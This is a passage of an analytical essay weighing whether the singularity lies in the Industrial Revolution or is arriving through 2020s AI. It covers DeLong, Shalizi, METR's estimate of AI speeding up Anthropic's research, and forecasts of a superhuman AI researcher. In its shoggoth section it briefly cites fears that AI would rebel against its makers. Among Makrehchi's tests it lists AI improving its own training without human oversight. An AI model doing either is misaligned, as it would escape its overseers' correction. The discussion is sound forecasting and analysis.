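Vinge's network route would also include people who think at ordinary speed, so the presence of people can't disqualify the laboratory. The problem is that only people could do the laboratory's thinking. By 1900, slide rules and punched-card machines did some of the arithmetic, but people supplied every hypothesis and design. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* proposes counting an organization's information technology as part of the organization. That helps the case for a modern company, whose computers can take over more of the work and keep getting faster, but it does little for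 a dye works with a filing cabinet and a telegraph.

### DeLong's two stages

Bradford DeLong, the economic historian whose output figures Hanson used, defends Shalizi's conclusion in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He argues from how people spend their lives and does not claim that anything superhuman appeared. For most of history, typical people farmed, herded, spun, wove and dug. In the richest societies today, few people do these things, and those who do mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research or manage one another.

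DeLong also thinks the change altered what history is about. Before 1800, an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as the background to wars and dynasties. Since about 1750, economic change has been the main story. He divides it into the century of the British Industrial Revolution, from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and the period from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns into which he expects the human world to grow.

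This account meets Kurzweil's condition of an irreversible transformation but does not address Vinge's condition of a greater intelligence. It also makes Shalizi's end date of 1918 hard to defend, because DeLong's second stage runs almost a century past it, although DeLong dates "the real singularity" from 1776 to 1914 in his introduction to the same text. He estimated in 2013 that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. By 1918, the transformation was well advanced in Britain, Germany and the United States, but most people elsewhere still worked the land.

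In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason agrees with Shalizi that the singularity has ended. He adds that technological innovation had been slower over the past half-century than in any other fifty-year period since the end of the 18th century. He says any reasonable measure would show this but doesn't give one, and computing is an obvious exception. A reader replied that the Industrial Revolution was still going on in countries such as China.

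### Language models as younger relatives

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Shalizi extended his argument about the past to AI. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) respond to a popular internet drawing of a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from an H. P. Lovecraft novel, hiding behind a smiling mask. In the novel, the shoggoths rebel against their makers, and people who shared the drawing feared that AI would too. Farrell and Shalizi accept the comparison but say that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls these older systems "slow-AI", though he notes that they aren't artificial intelligences in the usual sense.

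These systems all simplify more human knowledge than anyone could hold, and they leave out most of the detail. A price summarises the situation of countless buyers and sellers, a census category millions of households, and a language model the statistical patterns in an enormous body of text.

In *On Shoggothim*, a note on the essay, Shalizi (2023) mentions a difference that matters for Vinge's definition. Markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", while a language model takes in what people have already written. Once trained, it can produce text at the speed of its hardware, without waiting for a person to think of each step. The strongest objection to a nineteenth-century singularity is that everything ran at human speed. That objection doesn't automatically apply to language models, however much they resemble markets in other ways.

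Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans made the comparison in an academic paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). Cultural technologies, such as writing and print, let people use information that others have accumulated, and social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, also reorganize it. They argue that large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Steam and electricity changed society too, but the paper doesn't count them as cultural or social technologies, so on this view the best parallels to AI in the Industrial Revolution are its exchanges and government offices.

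Farrell and colleagues argue that large models aren't intelligent agents because they don't test and revise a picture of the world by acting in it, as people and animals do. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do this, but in March 2025 they judged that all existing systems were very far from it. That judgement might not hold for later systems, but this wouldn't affect the paper's claims about markets and bureaucracies.

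In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi write that the Singularity "began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution" and describe AI as a further stage of what they call the Long Industrial Revolution. If the Singularity is still entering new stages, it can't have been over by 1918, and this new version is easier to reconcile with DeLong's dates.

Evans now draws a very different conclusion from the same comparison. With Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, he writes that earlier intelligence explosions came from new social units rather than better brains, and that the next one has already begun among people and AI agents. Language and writing count as intelligence explosions under this account, and the Industrial Revolution might too. Farrell and Shalizi see nothing in institutions or current AI that one could reasonably call intentions. If Shalizi is right, the nineteenth century had the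 upheaval of a singularity without the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

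## Whether artificial intelligence in the 2020s meets the definitions

People did all the thinking in nineteenth-century markets and offices, but today's AI systems do some of it. Some people who build these systems say the singularity has begun. Other writers class AI with electricity or steam.

### What "the singularity has begun" means

"We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He never defines the singularity, but he borrows from several earlier accounts of it. The event horizon is the black-hole image associated with Vinge, and Altman's description of progress as a single smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind is Kurzweil's. Altman also calls the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the loop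 in Good's intelligence explosion.

By Vinge's definition, Altman's essay puts the singularity in the future, because he writes that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". He also says that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but he bases this on the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it, which shows its influence rather than its intelligence. Otherwise he describes gradual change, in which wonders become routine and people find new things to do. The Industrial Revolution fits that description equally well, and Altman uses it as his example of how people adapt to new kinds of work.

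In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had said much the same in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautions that Altman wasn't claiming to have built a machine that matches people's general abilities or one that can improve itself endlessly. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that in May Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, more cautiously placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity and thought AI might have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Under Vinge's definition, even an impact that large wouldn't count as a singularity unless a greater-than-human intelligence caused it.

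Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a narrower claim in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", though not yet fully autonomously, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He dated the change to "roughly this summer" and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, in a passage quoted in *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. His claim is about the runaway improvement that Vinge predicted, but Vinge defined the Singularity by the creation of a greater-than-human mind. Amodei wanted companies to slow down to gain another year or two before their models reached "critical levels of capability", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's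 3 steps to pace AI development*, so he too thought the most important systems were still to come.

### The case for a normal technology

The opposing view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They argue mainly that the effects will come slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to learn to use the products and reorganize their work around them. These later stages take decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came a generation later, when engineers designed factories around many small motors.

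Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. This argument resembles Deutsch's reply to Vinge and has the same weakness, because a person may add little once the tool does nearly all the work.

The argument about slow adoption is strong evidence against a sudden change in the economy or in everyday life. It is much weaker evidence against a singularity as Vinge defines it, because his definition doesn't depend on economic effects. The argument applies least to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research months before they sell it.

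Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a position between the two camps. He uses "singularity" to mean a break after which familiar laws, trends and means of government quickly stop working. He argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because societies eventually brought each one under control with new institutions. He writes that the Industrial Revolution broke the old limits on growth but came in waves and stayed within political and resource constraints, and he calls such events phase transitions.

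This standard makes it almost impossible to find a singularity in the past, because anyone who writes the history of an upheaval lives in a society that survived and adapted to it. The result would be less clear if Makrehchi looked only at how things seemed at the time. Britain had no effective factory inspection until 1833, some sixty years after Arkwright's first water-powered mill.

Makrehchi expects AI to be governable in its typical effects but thinks that its worst outcomes could still amount to a singularity. He proposes five tests for whether that is happening:

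- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- The systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
- Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, where earlier changes gave them years to adapt.

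The labour market had not failed the last test by the summer of 2026. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, points out that companies were quietly rehiring people after boasting that AI would let them cut staff. The self-improvement test matters most for Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions, and the evidence about it has been much better since November 2026.

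### Superhuman at mathematics, unreliable at a day's work

AI systems now do some things that no person has managed. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The problem is to determine whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth or can break down after a finite time. A foundation had offered a million dollars for the answer since 2000. If the proof is correct, the model solved a problem that had defeated every mathematician who tried it.

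This is a much broader ability than playing chess, but it is still superiority in one field. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, measures something closer to ordinary work. It estimates how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, for a model to complete it half the time. Early in 2025, the figure for Anthropic's models was a little under an hour. By June 2026, it was more than a working day, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Despite this huge improvement, a model that fails at half of its day-long tasks is not superhuman at that work, however quickly it finishes the others.

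The same article describes progress as uneven. Designing new algorithms seemed a fairly safe job for people until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it. AI research also includes negotiating for access to collections of papers that nobody has digitised, because models need new training data, and that may stay a human job for some time.

In July 2026, Marcus applied Good's standard for an ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks he had listed for a bet eighteen months earlier. He judged that AI could do no more than two. Marcus is not a neutral judge, and the models have improved since. But the exact count doesn't affect whether AI meets Good's definition or Vinge's stricter wordings, because a machine that fails at even one important kind of thinking doesn't surpass people at all of them.

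Vinge's looser wording is harder to apply because it doesn't specify which abilities count. He assumed that a mind able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics could also do easier work. The models of 2026 don't fit that assumption, and Altman's phrase "smarter than people in many ways" describes them better.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the runaway comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company's staff had moved from writing code themselves to using agents that write and edit whole files. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research in August, by the company's own rating. It also said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

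METR then published an independent assessment, for which it took no payment. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

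The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

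Anthropic was also using more computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that these can't account for how long it has lasted.

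Together, these estimates suggest that AI by itself somewhat less than doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, AI added about 0.7, which alone would have brought the pace to 1.7. METR's estimate is therefore closer to Anthropic's September statement than it first appears, and the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster. In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the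 research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed a factor of 2. METR read the private version and, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

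People still direct the work. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the speed-up came from researchers who used models as assistants, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. By late 2026, AI was materially improving AI, but no system METR described met the condition in Makrehchi's test that it do so without human oversight.

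### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A runaway requires each step of progress to take less time than the previous step of the same size. Suppose the pace doubles, so that a step that used to take twelve months now takes six. If every later step also takes six months, progress is faster but steady. One year of noisy benchmark scores isn't enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they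 must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

progress in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, doubling the left-hand side requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to about ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find. She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for each day outside.

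Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But in an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the square root. It would be higher if experiments matter more than labour, and lower if they matter less.

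Her argument implies that Anthropic needs ever more help from AI just to keep progress at its new pace, and that the pace will rise further only if better models add research ability faster than the problems get harder. Cunningham and co-authors judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's later report found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, which weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the newsletter thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

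Several forecasters changed their minds after reading METR's report. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives 2027 a little less than even odds and complains that people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. They disagree about when a superhuman researcher will appear, but all of them treat it as not yet existing in November 2026.

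### Growth, and the meaning of "transformative AI"

Hanson's definition requires a switch to a much faster growth mode. The International Monetary Fund put world growth in 2025 at a little over 3 percent, a rate that doubles output in about 22 years. This is slower than the industrial mode's doubling time of 15 years, so by this measure nothing like a singularity had begun.

The early part of a switch might not show up in total output, though, as may have happened in industrialising Britain. If AI made up 0.1 percent of the world economy and doubled every year while the rest grew by 3 percent, total growth would still be under 6 percent after five years, but AI would be half of the economy after a little over ten. The economist John Quiggin (2026) doubts that anything like this is coming, and jokes in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty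 years away. He reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil and considers its discussion of the demand for computing the part most relevant to today's debate. Demand matters because a product can improve very quickly without coming to dominate the economy. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same amount on it.

People who want to discuss AI's large economic effects without defining intelligence often use the term "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy introduced it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. As a foundation, it cared mainly about consequences. It also wanted to include machines that change the world even though they fall short of people in many respects, which a definition based on human-level intelligence would exclude. The two revolutions are convenient benchmarks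 because few people doubt that they changed how nearly everyone lives.

The comparison is vague, so Cotra set a numerical threshold in a 2020 forecasting report. Software had to be able to raise world growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

| Standard | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth in 2025 | a little over 3% | about 22 years |
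| Hanson's industrial mode | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Cotra's 2020 test for transformative AI | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Hanson's next growth mode | 16-fold or more | 22–91 days |

Transformative AI is a lower standard than Vinge's because the Industrial Revolution brought change on the required scale without any mind greater than a human's. Cheap machines that did ordinary office work as well as an average clerk might bring change on that scale again. Someone can therefore predict transformative AI within a few years and still think Vinge's Singularity will never happen.

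### What exists of Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil still expects people to merge with AI by 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done", and he called this a way for people to expand who they are. His definition of a merger requires a direct connection that adds computing power to the brain, so using a chatbot does not qualify.

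None of the tiny robots that Kurzweil expects to carry signals to and from the brain is in use, and no implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. Brain implants have, however, begun to restore lost abilities. In 2026, researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health enabled people with paralysis to control a digital figure's speech and gestures at the same time, according to C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial*. Engineers are still working to keep implants safe and their signals stable over time.

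The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in the Fortune feature that someone who is enhanced enough may no longer be the same person, and so could end their own life without knowing it. If she is right, devices could meet Kurzweil's technical conditions without letting people continue as something greater, which is what he wants from them.

Kurzweil's shorter definitions are easier to meet. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, the change is rapid by any historical standard, but it is too early to know whether AI has irreversibly transformed human life. His longer account also requires progress that unenhanced people can't follow. At Anthropic, unenhanced people were still choosing the direction of the research in October 2026.

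### Vinge's forecast with four years left

Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Nothing available then came close to meeting his definition. His more careful statement, that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, could still prove right.

The close partnership of people and computers is the route on Vinge's list that best fits events at Anthropic. If Cotra's estimate is right, a researcher using the company's models does ten days of work in one, which resembles Vinge's weakly superhuman mind. Vinge probably wouldn't have counted it, because his example of such a mind ran a million times as fast as a human one.

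The AI Futures Project's forecasts would put the singularity within Vinge's window, which ends in 2030, but they cover two systems that fit his definition to different degrees. Its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. That system would be better than people at one occupation, so it might start the runaway without meeting Vinge's stricter wordings. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a system would come much closer to what Vinge had in mind, and even if it came three years later than that, it would still arrive by the end of 2030.
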